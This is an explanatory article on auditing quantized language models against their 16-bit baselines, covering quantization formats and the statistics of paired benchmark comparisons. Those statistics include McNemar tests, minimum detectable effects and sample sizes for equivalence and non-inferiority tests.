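# Benchmark audits of quantized language models: what a small subsample and a single prompt template can and cannot establish

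## What a quantization audit measures

Quantization compresses a trained language model by storing its numbers at lower precision. These are mostly weights, the billions of numbers set during training, which developers usually publish at 16 bits each. Rounding them to 8 or 4 bits cuts the memory they occupy by half or three quarters. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about eight billion weights, *Exploring the Trade-Offs* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 gigabytes of storage at 16 bits, 8 at 8 bits and 4 at 4 bits. The saving often determines whether a given machine can run the model. Quantization also speeds up text generation. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) found that memory traffic, nearly all of it weights, limits generation speed on a consumer graphics card.

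Rounding discards information, and the resulting loss of accuracy is hard to predict. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (Zhuang, Li and Fan, 2026) treats predicting it from the weights alone as an open problem. So whoever ships a quantized model usually audits it by running the original and the quantized version on a benchmark and comparing their scores. The baseline is the original at its usual 16-bit precision. It is compared with a build, which is one particular quantized checkpoint (a saved set of weights) together with the software and settings that serve it. A few recent models have no obvious 16-bit original. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI's gpt-oss, which comes with most of its weights already at about 4 bits.

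### How the rounding works

The simplest method picks a scale and rounds to the nearest whole number. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, give the 8-bit version, in which a weight w becomes an integer q:

q = round(c · w), where c = 127 / (largest absolute value in the group)

The software recovers the weight by dividing q by c. If the largest weight in the group is 0.5 and the weight of interest is 0.12, then c is 254, the product is 30.48, the file stores 30, and the software recovers 0.118. With 4 bits and integers from −7 to 7, c falls to 14, the product is 1.68, the file stores 2, and the software recovers 0.143. The error is about twelve times larger. One very large weight makes the rounding coarser for every other weight in the group, because it lowers c and leaves the ordinary weights only a few integers to round to. Most methods therefore split the weights into small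 blocks, of 64 weights each in QLoRA, and give each block its own scale.

Quantization usually targets weights, but it can also be applied to activations and the key-value cache. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes afresh for every input. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025) explain in *“Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death”?* that activations are hard to round accurately because a few of them can be 100 times larger than the average. The key-value cache stores what the model has already computed about the preceding text, so the model doesn't have to repeat that work for each new word. The cache grows with the length of the text, and *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) describes it as a major memory bottleneck for long texts and large batches of requests.

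Engineers write W4A16 for 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 for 8-bit weights and activations. This shorthand omits the cache, which an operator can quantize while leaving the weights at 16 bits. Kübler and colleagues tested that configuration separately.

Six names recur in the literature on audits:

- NF4 is the 4-bit number format that QLoRA introduced. Its 16 levels follow the quantiles of a normal distribution, so they lie closest together near zero, where most weights are. The software expands the weights back to 16 bits before computing with them.
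- GPTQ, from Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, rounds the weights of one layer at a time, typically to 3 or 4 bits. After each step it adjusts the weights still waiting their turn, to compensate for the error on a small sample of calibration text.
- AWQ rests on the finding of Lin and colleagues that protecting about 1% of the weights removes much of the error. The method finds those weights by the size of the activations they multiply, and scales them up before rounding.
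- LLM.int8(), from Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, multiplies more than 99.9% of values at 8 bits and keeps the few dimensions with extreme values at 16.
- FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format, with finer steps near zero than far from it. For weights and activations, Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022), in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, recommend the variant with four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. INT8, by contrast, spaces its levels evenly.
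- GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers. A GGUF file can hold weights at many different precisions, so the name alone does not fix the number of bits.

Researchers claimed from the start that these methods were harmless. Frantar and colleagues reported "negligible accuracy degradation" at 3 or 4 bits, and the LLM.int8() paper reported no degradation at 8 bits. Whether a benchmark can support such a claim depends on how it produces its score.

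### From items to a score

A benchmark is a collection of items, usually questions with known answers. MMLU, one of the most common, has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The evaluation software inserts each item into a prompt template, a fixed wording and layout. Zhuang and colleagues tried a standard template for MMLU that begins with "Question:" and ends with "Answer:", a compact one with "Q:" and "Options:", and one that puts the options in running text and ends with "The answer is". The settings also determine how many solved examples come before the question. Lee and colleagues used 25 for each item of ARC-Challenge, a science test, and five for each item of MMLU.

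A scoring rule then marks the model's output right or wrong. In log-likelihood scoring, the software checks the probability the model gives to each option and takes the most probable one as its answer. In generated-answer scoring, the model writes text and a program extracts the answer from it. Either method can score the same questions. The standard protocol for MMLU uses log-likelihoods, but Kurtić and colleagues scored one version of it by generated answers, following guidelines from Meta, the model's developer.

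The way answers are extracted from a model's output can distort its accuracy score. In a small test on one unquantized model, Singh (2026, *Certifying Compressed Language Models*) changed only the rule for extracting answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical output.

Accuracy is the share of items scored right. Kübler and colleagues separate the accuracy observed on N items from the accuracy a model would have over the whole distribution from which those items come. An audit uses observed accuracy to estimate accuracy over the distribution. The population effect, δ, is the true fall in accuracy from the baseline to the quantized model over all the items the audit is meant to represent. These definitions require each item to be scored right or wrong, as in multiple-choice tests, exact-answer math and code that passes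 or fails on a single attempt. Singh notes that graded summaries, ratings by another language model and perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) do not provide such scores.

Auditors who stop at a hundred items do so mostly to save compute. The benchmark suite that Kübler and colleagues ran has 25,282 items, and an auditor must run each one on the baseline and on every build under consideration. Even a well-equipped group, Kurtić and colleagues, skipped a long-text benchmark for the 405-billion-weight Llama because it required too much compute for their cluster. An auditor with one rented graphics card and half a dozen candidate builds will be tempted to draw a subsample, meaning the n items actually run from a larger benchmark.

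A second template would double the computation again. Keeping the default template also makes scores comparable with published ones, since evaluation software ships with standard settings. Lee and colleagues matched their settings to a public leaderboard for this reason. According to Zhuang and colleagues, an audit typically produces a single accuracy figure per model and benchmark, and a verdict that 4-bit inference "preserves" or "slightly degrades" performance.

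### One hundred items

Consider an audit of this kind. It has 100 items and one template. The baseline answers 70 correctly and a 4-bit build answers 69. The auditor, having kept the result for each item, can sort them into a 2×2 table:

| | Build right | Build wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| Baseline wrong | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

The build lost five items that the baseline had right and gained four that the baseline had wrong. Two quantities follow:

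net change = (gained − lost) / n = (4 − 5) / 100 = −1 point

discordance rate = (gained + lost) / n = (4 + 5) / 100 = 9%

Here, "point" means percentage point. The net change is the difference in accuracy that reports usually give. The discordance rate, ρ, is the share of items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong; some papers call it the flip rate or churn. The table gives estimates of both from a sample of one hundred items, and a different hundred would give somewhat different estimates.

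Different tables can produce the same two accuracies. A build that lost one item and gained none would also score 69, with a discordance rate of 1%. A build that lost 31 items and gained all 30 of the baseline's failures would score 69 too, with a discordance rate of 61%. An auditor who keeps only the accuracies, 70% and 69%, cannot tell these builds apart, though the second would feel like a different model to anyone using it. Even the full table misses some changes, because it counts an item that both models get wrong as agreement even when their wrong answers differ.

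The 91 items on which the two models agree don't help determine which is more accurate. Kübler and colleagues take this point from the statistician Quinn McNemar, who published it in 1947. The quantized build is truly worse exactly when, among the items on which the models disagree, it is more likely to lose a correct answer than to gain one.

### Three conclusions that reports run together

What may the auditor conclude from five losses and four gains?

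Concluding that quantization degraded the model requires losses to outnumber gains by more than chance would readily produce. Five losses and four gains don't meet that standard, since a fair coin tossed nine times comes up heads at least five times in half of all trials. The McNemar test formalizes this comparison.

The auditor also cannot conclude that the degradation is small. To test that claim, the auditor must declare a margin ε before the run, such as two points, and then use an equivalence or non-inferiority test to check whether the data rule out a larger loss. These data do not rule it out. With nine discordant items in 100, the standard error of the difference is about three points, so a build with a true loss of five points could easily have produced this table.

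The remaining possibility is that the audit was too small to settle the matter. Its power, the probability of detecting a real loss of a given size, was low for every loss the auditor was likely to care about. Singh calls this a "gray zone", in which the quantized model is neither detectably worse nor demonstrably equivalent, and found that most of the public comparisons he examined fell in it. Auditors tend to report such results as "no significant degradation", which most readers will take to mean that the degradation is small. Zhuang and colleagues make the same complaint about the phrase "small effect", which can describe either a small loss in the population or a protocol that could not have detected a small loss.

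An audit can detect a loss and also show that it is tolerable. Suppose the same percentages had come from 20,000 independent items, with 1,000 lost and 800 gained. The standard error would shrink to about 0.2 points. The auditor could then say that the build is worse than the baseline, but by less than two points. Many buyers would gladly accept that loss for a build that needs a quarter of the memory.

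### To what the result extends

Each of these conclusions applies to some population of cases, which reports seldom name. The nearest such population is the rest of the benchmark, and results generalize to it, within sampling error, if the items were drawn at random. A hundred consecutive questions from a benchmark sorted by subject may cover only law and medicine, so their results cannot be assumed to hold for the other subjects.

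The measured effect of quantization can also change with the prompt template. If a second template lowers both models' scores by four points, the effect is unchanged. But if it lowers the baseline's score by four points and the quantized build's by seven, a one-point loss under the first template becomes a four-point loss under the second. This variation is the template interaction, and adding items under the first template will never reveal it.

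Lee and colleagues quantized the 405-billion-weight Llama-3.1 to 4 bits with AWQ, and its average score over six older benchmarks rose by 0.3 points. But its score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions, fell from 76.2 to 47.5. The fault may lie in that particular build rather than in AWQ generally, but an auditor who ran only the older benchmarks would have missed this drop.

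Finally, the model that users reach may differ from the one audited. The audit tested a build with particular software and settings, and operators change those. Kübler and colleagues point out that the same weights can give different answers on different hardware, under different serving software, or in a different batch of requests, even with random word choice switched off. An operator may also turn on a quantized key-value cache after the audit to fit more users on a machine, and the 70 and 69 in the table then no longer describe the configuration in use.

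## The smallest loss a subsample can detect

The hundred-item audit, with five losses and four gains, had a standard error of about three points. An auditor can estimate the standard error before running any items, and it limits how small a loss the audit can reliably detect.

### The variance of a paired difference

Let D be the difference between the two models on one item. It is +1 when the baseline is right and the build wrong, −1 when the build is right and the baseline wrong, and 0 when both are right or both wrong. Averaged over the whole population of items, D equals δ, the true fall in accuracy. Its square is 1 on every discordant item and 0 on all others, so D² averages ρ. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives

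Var(D) = ρ − δ²

The observed loss is the mean of D over n items, so its standard error is √((ρ − δ²)/n). The δ² term rarely matters. A loss of two points contributes 0.0004, against a discordance rate of perhaps 0.10, so auditors can use a simpler form:

standard error ≈ √(ρ/n)

For the running example this is √(0.09/100), or 3 points.

An auditor who kept only the two accuracies doesn't know ρ. The usual fallback treats the scores as if each model had answered its own set of questions, and adds the two variances. With p for accuracy,

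unpaired standard error ≈ √(2p(1 − p)/n)

At 70% accuracy and 100 items, ignoring the pairing gives a standard error of 6.5 points for the difference between the models, more than twice the paired figure. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so an auditor who ignores the pairing needs about 4.7 times as many items to reach the same precision.

Pairing helps because both models tend to get the same questions wrong. Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that pairing reduces the variance of the score difference by twice the covariance between the two models' scores. This covariance is unusually high for a build and its baseline. Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that the paired variance is usually close to p(1 − p), half the unpaired figure. At 50% accuracy,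 this means a discordance rate of about 25%. Most of the quantized builds that Kübler and colleagues measured disagreed with their baselines on only 3% to 13% of items.

Power calculators can lead an auditor to plan for too few items. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, tried five power calculators and formulas on a comparison between models with 65% and 60% accuracy and a correlation of 0.30 between their scores. The correct sample size was 1,028 items. Three of the five, including the widely used G*Power, return a figure based on the variance of one model. A user who multiplies that figure by one minus the correlation, as a textbook adjustment for pairing suggests, gets 515.

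### The minimum detectable effect

A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed loss lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Suppose the true loss is δ. Observed losses then scatter around δ in roughly a bell curve, and 80% of them exceed the point that lies 0.84 standard errors below δ. For the test to succeed in 80% of audits, that point must reach the 1.96 threshold. The true loss must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

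minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(ρ/n)

Zhuang and colleagues adapted this bound from classical sample-size planning, and propose that auditors commit to it before they run anything. In points of accuracy, it gives:

| Items (n) | ρ = 5% | ρ = 10% | ρ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.9 | 12.5 | 17.7 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| 500 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

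Halving the detectable loss takes four times as many items. Solving the formula for n gives n = 7.84 × ρ/δ², so at a discordance rate of 10% an auditor needs 1,960 items to detect a two-point loss and 7,840 to detect a one-point loss. A hundred items are enough to detect a broken build, such as the 4-bit Llama that lost 29 points on IFEval, but far too few to detect the losses of a point or two that auditors usually argue about. Testing only for degradation replaces 1.96 with 1.645, which lowers the detectable loss at n = 100 slightly, from 8.9 points to 7.9.

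If the assumptions hold, an audit has at least an 80% chance of detecting a loss above the bound. It may also detect a smaller loss, but with lower probability. With 100 items and a discordance rate of 10%, the two-sided test has about a 35% chance of detecting a true loss of five points and a 16% chance of detecting one of three points. Zhuang and colleagues therefore call losses below the bound "not guaranteed-detectable".

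A small audit that detects a modest loss will overestimate it. In the audit just described, an observed loss must be at least 6.2 points to count as significant, so if the true loss is three points, every significant result will overstate it by a factor of at least two. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) describe this problem for language research in general in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, and they also found published comparisons well below the detectable range. On WNLI, a test set of 147 items, the minimum detectable effect was about 5.3 points, but the papers that claimed improvements reported 1.7 points on average.

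The auditor must estimate ρ in advance from earlier builds or a pilot run. Zhuang and colleagues recommend checking that estimate afterwards against the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the observed rate, because a small sample also gives an imprecise estimate of ρ. Nine discordant items in 100 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. At that rate the minimum detectable effect is 11.3 points, so an auditor who had planned on 10% should report 11.3 points instead of the smaller effect calculated from 10%.

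### The McNemar test with nine discordant items

The McNemar test compares the discordant items with tosses of a fair coin. The exact one-sided version, which Kübler and colleagues use, takes as its p-value the probability of at least as many heads as there were losses. With nine discordant items in 100, the possibilities that favor the baseline are:

| Losses | Gains | Observed drop | Exact one-sided p-value |
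|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 point | 50.0% |
| 6 | 3 | 3 points | 25.4% |
| 7 | 2 | 5 points | 9.0% |
| 8 | 1 | 7 points | 2.0% |
| 9 | 0 | 9 points | 0.2% |

At the 5% level, the test rejects only if there are at least eight losses, which is an observed drop of at least seven points. A build that scored 65 against the baseline's 70 would therefore pass. With four or fewer discordant items the test can never reject, because even four losses out of four would occur by chance one time in sixteen, which is more than 5%.

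With nine discordant items, the jump from 9.0% to 2.0% means that the test raises a false alarm in 2% of cases, although the auditor was prepared to accept 5%. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that the two-sided exact test has a false-alarm rate barely above 3% even with 100 pairs, and loses power as a result. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed outcome. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they examined, and it was almost as powerful as the large-sample version of the test.

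That large-sample version divides the difference between losses and gains by the square root of their sum, and compares the result with a normal curve. For seven losses and two gains, the ratio is 5/3 and the one-sided p-value is 4.8%. The mid-p version gives 5.5% and the exact version 9.0%. An auditor who chose the version after seeing the data could pass or fail the same build, so the choice belongs in the plan. The gap is smaller in larger samples, but it can still matter. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 items, Kotawala reports a comparison of two models in which the p-value was 4.9% under the large-sample test and 5.4% under the exact one.

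The normal approximation is unreliable here because the effective sample is only the nine discordant items out of the hundred in the audit. Card and colleagues suggest computing power more reliably by simulating many audits with an assumed n, δ and ρ, running the planned test on each, and counting the rejections. For 100 items, a discordance rate of 9% and a true loss of five points, the exact one-sided test rejects in about 37% of audits, whereas the normal approximation gives 51%.

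Confidence intervals have the same weakness. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated benchmarks with known true accuracies and checked how often these fell within the usual intervals, which rely on the normal approximation justified by the central limit theorem (CLT). At 100 items, nominal 95% intervals for a single model contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and intervals for paired comparisons also contained the true difference too rarely in small samples. The formula fails outright when the sample contains no discordant items, because the estimated standard error is then zero. If a build disagrees with its baseline on 3% of the population, about one in twenty samples of 100 items will contain no discordant items. For small paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which don't shrink to zero width in such samples.

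### Why discordance hides a loss

A higher discordance rate gives the McNemar test more items to work with, so one might expect it to help. For a given net loss it does the opposite. Consider two builds that are both truly two points worse than the baseline:

- One has a discordance rate of 4%. It loses 3% of items and gains 1%, so three quarters of its discordant items are losses.
- The other has a discordance rate of 20%. It loses 11% and gains 9%, so only 55% of its discordant items are losses.

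A coin that lands heads 75% of the time is much easier to tell from a fair coin than one that lands heads 55% of the time. The second build gives five times as many tosses per hundred items, but that isn't enough to make up for the weaker bias. By the formula above, an auditor needs 784 items to detect the first build's loss and 3,920 to detect the second's. Kübler and colleagues express this relation as a signal-to-noise ratio, δ × √(n/ρ), which falls as ρ rises.

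The exact test shows the same pattern in a hundred-item audit. To reject, it requires an observed drop of five points when five items are discordant, seven points when nine are, and ten points when twenty are. An auditor who wants to detect a two-point loss therefore cannot work out the necessary sample size from the size of the loss alone.

### Items that are not independent draws

The formula and the test both treat the items as independent random draws from the population. Many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage, and these carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Survey statisticians measure the cost with the design effect:

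design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of sampled items per group, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how similar the results within a group are. The design effect multiplies the variance and therefore the number of items an auditor needs.

A score can vary much more when many of its items come from the same source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied GSM-Symbolic, which turns each of its grade-school math problems into many variants. With 100 items made up of one variant from each of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 100 items made up of ten variants from each of ten problems, it was 9.2 points. Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

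Those figures describe the score of a single model. In a paired comparison, some of the problem cancels because a difficult passage lowers both models' scores. Kotawala measured what remains, using paired differences between neighboring models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 14 subject categories. The median intraclass correlation was 0.001, but with about 859 items per subject in the full benchmark, even this raised the variance by a factor of 1.9. For one pair, whose gap came mostly from particular subjects, the factor was 31.5, and the number of items needed rose from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. These pairs were different models, and a quantized build may differ from its baseline more evenly across subjects. But if quantization damages one skill, such as arithmetic, the losses will cluster in the subjects that depend on it.

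Zhuang and colleagues list MMLU's grouping into 57 subjects as one violation of their assumptions. The grouping has little effect on a random sample of 100 items, because each subject contributes fewer than two items on average. Even Kotawala's largest intraclass correlation, 0.036, would give a design effect of only about 1.2 for 100 items spread over 14 subjects. Grouping becomes a serious problem when the auditor samples whole subjects, or runs the full benchmark and wants to generalize to subjects it doesn't cover.

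When an audit draws on very few groups, its own data can't be used to tell whether its confidence intervals are reliable. Qiu took 40 tasks at a time from two of the 12 software repositories in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and computed 95% intervals by resampling whole repositories. Only 53% contained the true score. Choosing repositories with equal probability, regardless of size, also pushed the average score three to four points below the true one. The standard error does not include this bias, and a larger sample drawn the same way would not remove it.

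### Answers that vary from run to run

The bound of Zhuang and colleagues also assumes that each model gives the same answer every time. Log-likelihood scoring comes close to this, but generated answers often vary because operators usually run models at a positive temperature, which makes the choice of each word partly random. When Kübler and colleagues ran an unquantized Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.3, about 20% of the items flipped in each run. At that discordance rate, the minimum detectable effect for 100 items is 12.5 points before quantization changes any answers. The McNemar test keeps its false-alarm rate but has little power left.

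Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise. Miller splits the variance of the paired difference into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the randomness of the answers. Averaging K answers per question divides the second part by K and leaves the first unchanged. In Miller's worked example with 198 questions, going from one answer to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang found that between typical pairs of models, the randomness of the answers usually contributes more variance than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a paired difference between typical models had to reach about 8 points to be significant with one answer per problem, and 2 to 4 points with averaging. Averaged scores are fractions, so the auditor must replace the McNemar test with one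 that accepts them, such as a paired t-test or the permutation test of Kübler and colleagues.

Setting the temperature to zero takes less computation, but Miller advises against it unless the auditor wants to know how the model behaves at that setting, because the change can shift the score itself. In one of his examples, a model's expected accuracy on true/false questions rises from 67% to 75% when the randomness is removed. An audit at temperature zero would then not measure the accuracy that users of the randomized version get.

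### Fixed benchmarks and split samples

Sometimes the auditor wants to know only how the build would score on the full benchmark. If the n items are a random sample, without repeats, from a benchmark of N items, the standard error shrinks by the finite-population correction:

corrected standard error = √(ρ/n) × √(1 − n/N)

For 500 items out of 1,000, this correction reduces the standard error by 29%. For 100 items out of MMLU-Pro's 12,032, it reduces it by less than half a percent. When n equals N, the sampling error vanishes, and the auditor knows the difference on that benchmark exactly, apart from any randomness in the answers. Qiu found that when the pool was small, leaving out the correction made predictions of how much grouping would widen the spread of scores wrong by 13% to 35%.

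The correction does not apply to claims about a population wider than the benchmark. Miller treats benchmark questions as draws from an infinite supply of similar questions, so even a complete run of the benchmark has sampling error. This is usually the right view for deployment, since users will send their own questions to the build. An auditor who applies the correction should therefore name the benchmark and limit the claim to it.

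Splitting a sample into groups offers no such gain. Suppose an auditor runs 500 items as five groups of 100. The average loss over the five groups has a standard error of √(ρ/500), the same as for the pooled sample, and Zhuang and colleagues note that the bound depends only on the total number of items. Testing the groups separately is worse. At a discordance rate of 10%, the pooled sample has about an 80% chance of detecting a four-point loss, while each group alone has about a 24% chance. The auditor could flag the build if any group shows a significant difference, but five independent tests at the 5% level raise at least one false alarm 23% of the time.

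The spread of scores between groups is also a poor standard for judging the loss. For a model with 45% accuracy, scores on groups of 100 items have a standard deviation of about 5 points from sampling alone. The paired loss over all 500 items has a standard error of 1.4 points at the same 10% discordance rate. An auditor would be wrong to dismiss a four-point loss for being smaller than the spread between groups, because it is nearly three times its own standard error.

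## When no degradation is found: a small effect or too little power

When an audit of 100 items finds no significant difference between a quantized build and its baseline, either quantization did little harm or the audit was too small to detect the harm it did. One way to weigh these explanations is to compare how often each would produce that result.

### The evidence in a null result

Suppose the discordance rate is 10%, and compare a build that has no true loss with one that has a true loss of two points. With 100 items, the standard error is √(0.10/100), or 3.16 points. If there is no loss, a two-sided test at the 5% level finds nothing in 95% of audits. If the loss is two points, the observed losses center on a value 2/3.16 = 0.63 standard errors above zero, and the chance of a significant result is

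Φ(0.63 − 1.96) + Φ(−0.63 − 1.96) = 0.092 + 0.005 = 0.097

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x. The other 90.3% of audits miss the loss. A null result is therefore only 0.95/0.903 = 1.05 times as likely without a loss as with one. An auditor who considered the two cases equally likely before the audit should now give "no loss" a probability of 51%.

This ratio is a likelihood ratio. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, a guide for biologists who want to show that an effect is absent, cites a proposal by the statistician Richard Royall to treat a ratio of 8 as moderately strong evidence and 32 as strong. At the same discordance rate, and against the same two-point loss, the ratio grows with the audit as follows:

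| Items | Audits that miss a two-point loss | Likelihood ratio of a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1.05 |
| 500 | 71% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 48% | 2.0 |
| 2,500 | 11% | 8.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.6% | 158 |

So a finding of no significant degradation is almost worthless as evidence against a two-point loss after 100 items, but very strong evidence after 5,000. The strength of the evidence also depends on the size of the loss. Audits with 100 items miss an eight-point loss about 28% of the time, which gives a ratio of 3.4.

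The calculation uses only whether the test found a significant loss. The counts behind that result can be more informative, but in the running example they are even less so. With nine discordant items, a build with no true loss produces five losses and four gains 24.6% of the time. If the true loss is two points and the discordance rate is 9%, each discordant item has a 61% chance of being a loss, and the same split also occurs 24.6% of the time. The observed loss of one point is halfway between the two hypotheses and favors neither. The counts favor no loss over a five-point loss by 2.8 to 1, still well short of Royall's threshold of 8.

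Medical statisticians have long warned against treating a nonsignificant result as evidence of no difference. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800. With 100 patients, the trial had a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the 95% confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

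Repeating small studies does not help if readers only count how many found a significant effect. Altman and Bland also describe the trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five of 24 trials found a significant benefit, but the combined results of all 24 showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors were slow to recognize the drugs' value because most trials looked negative. Readers could miss a real loss in the same way after two dozen small audits of one quantization method.

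The mistake is common. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a survey of 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence, 59 of which based the claim on a non-significant test for a difference. *JudgeSense* (2026), which studies how prompt wording affects models that grade other models' output, avoids the mistake. Of its 24 results on one task, nine fell within the range it treats as practically meaningless, but 13 came from samples too small to detect an effect of the reported size, so it did not report a null result for that task.

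### What the interval excludes

A confidence interval answers the auditor's question more directly than the test does, because it lists the losses that the data have not ruled out. In the running example the observed loss is 1 point and the standard error is 3, so the one-sided 95% upper limit is

1 + 1.645 × 3 = 5.9 points

The audit rules out only losses above about six points, so a true loss of two or five points remains compatible with the result. Nine discordant items are few for a normal approximation, but the exact binomial limit is almost the same if the discordance rate is held at 9%.

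The most favorable result an auditor could get from 100 items is no discordant items. The standard-error formula is useless in that case, but the simpler "rule of three" still gives a bound. *Missing data as data* describes this rule, due to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, which says that if an event never occurs in n cases, a 95% interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/n. With 100 items, the discordance rate could be as high as 3%. Accuracy can't fall by more than the discordance rate, so the loss is at most about 3 points.

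Even a perfect match on 100 items therefore does not rule out a two-point loss. Ruling out a loss of that size would take about 150 items with no disagreements, and ruling out a one-point loss would take 300. Such runs are rare for real builds. At a discordance rate of 10%, only about one audit in 38,000 would find no discordant items in a sample of 100.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

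The auditor can turn the interval into a formal test by changing the null hypothesis, which is usually that the models are equally accurate. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, recommend starting instead from the hypothesis that the effect is large (here, at least the margin ε) and calling it negligible only if the data reject that hypothesis.

A non-inferiority test asks only whether the build is worse by less than the margin. At the 5% level it passes if

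observed loss + 1.645 × standard error < ε

An equivalence test also has to rule out a gain as large as the margin. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests or TOST, adds the condition

observed loss − 1.645 × standard error > −ε

Together the two conditions require the 90% confidence interval to lie between −ε and ε. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each side is tested at a 5% error rate, and the true difference can't lie beyond both margins at once. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make classification decisions, tests non-inferiority at a stricter 2.5%, which corresponds to a 95% interval and requires more items.

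Non-inferiority is enough for most deployment decisions, since few buyers would object to a build that scores higher than expected. Equivalence matters when the build must stand in for the original, because an unexplained gain is then as troubling as a loss. This is the case, for example, in research that uses a 4-bit model because the 16-bit one doesn't fit on the available machine.

The required number of items follows from the same reasoning as the minimum detectable effect. For a non-inferiority test with 80% power and a true loss of δ,

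n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × ρ / (ε − δ)²

The denominator contains the distance between the true loss and the margin, so a build that is slightly worse than its baseline needs a much larger audit to pass. At a discordance rate of 10%, the approximate counts are:

| Margin | Non-inferiority, no true loss | Equivalence, no true difference | Either test, true loss of half the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,180 | 8,560 | 24,700 |
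| 2 points | 1,550 | 2,140 | 6,180 |
| 3 points | 687 | 952 | 2,750 |
| 5 points | 247 | 343 | 989 |

A hundred items fall far short of all of these. At the same discordance rate, they give 80% power only for a non-inferiority margin of about eight points. With a two-point margin, a build identical in accuracy to its baseline would pass the non-inferiority test only 16% of the time, because it would have to beat the baseline by more than three points by chance. It could never pass the equivalence test, because the 90% interval would be over ten points wide and would have to fit between margins four points apart.

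### A correction to Singh's sample sizes

Singh's published tables, which auditors may want to use for planning, understate the number of items needed to certify a compressed model. The tables are meant for the two-sided equivalence test with 80% power and a true difference of zero, but the formula behind them uses 0.84 for the power term, as in the non-inferiority formula above.

With no true difference, the equivalence test can fail on either side. The value 0.84 leaves a 20% chance of failing on each. These failures cannot happen together when the interval is narrow enough to fit between the margins, so the chances add up to 40% and the power is only 60%. To reach 80%, each side must fail no more than 10% of the time, which requires 1.28:

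(1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.02² ≈ 1,550 items, for 60% power

(1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.10 / 0.02² ≈ 2,140 items, for 80% power

*Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (Shieh, 2016) makes this distinction explicitly. Its formula halves the permitted failure rate when the true difference is zero and uses the full rate otherwise. Singh's appendix on the method explains why the 1.645 is one-sided but doesn't address the power term.

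An auditor can multiply Singh's counts by 1.39 to plan an equivalence test, or use them unchanged for a non-inferiority test, for which they are correct. The correction also reverses Singh's remark that detecting a difference takes more items than certifying equivalence at the same margin. At this discordance rate, a two-sided test needs about 1,960 items to detect a two-point loss, which is more than Singh's 1,550 for equivalence but fewer than the corrected 2,140. Singh does warn that the counts are minimums, since any true difference raises them. The error affects only planning, so a build that passes the equivalence test still passes, however the auditor chose the sample size.

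### Choosing a margin

All these counts depend on the margin, which no statistical formula supplies. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* suggests that investigators ask how much worse than the old treatment the new one could be and still be acceptable, given its benefits. The benefits of a quantized model are mostly lower memory use and higher speed, so an auditor can ask what else could run in the same memory.

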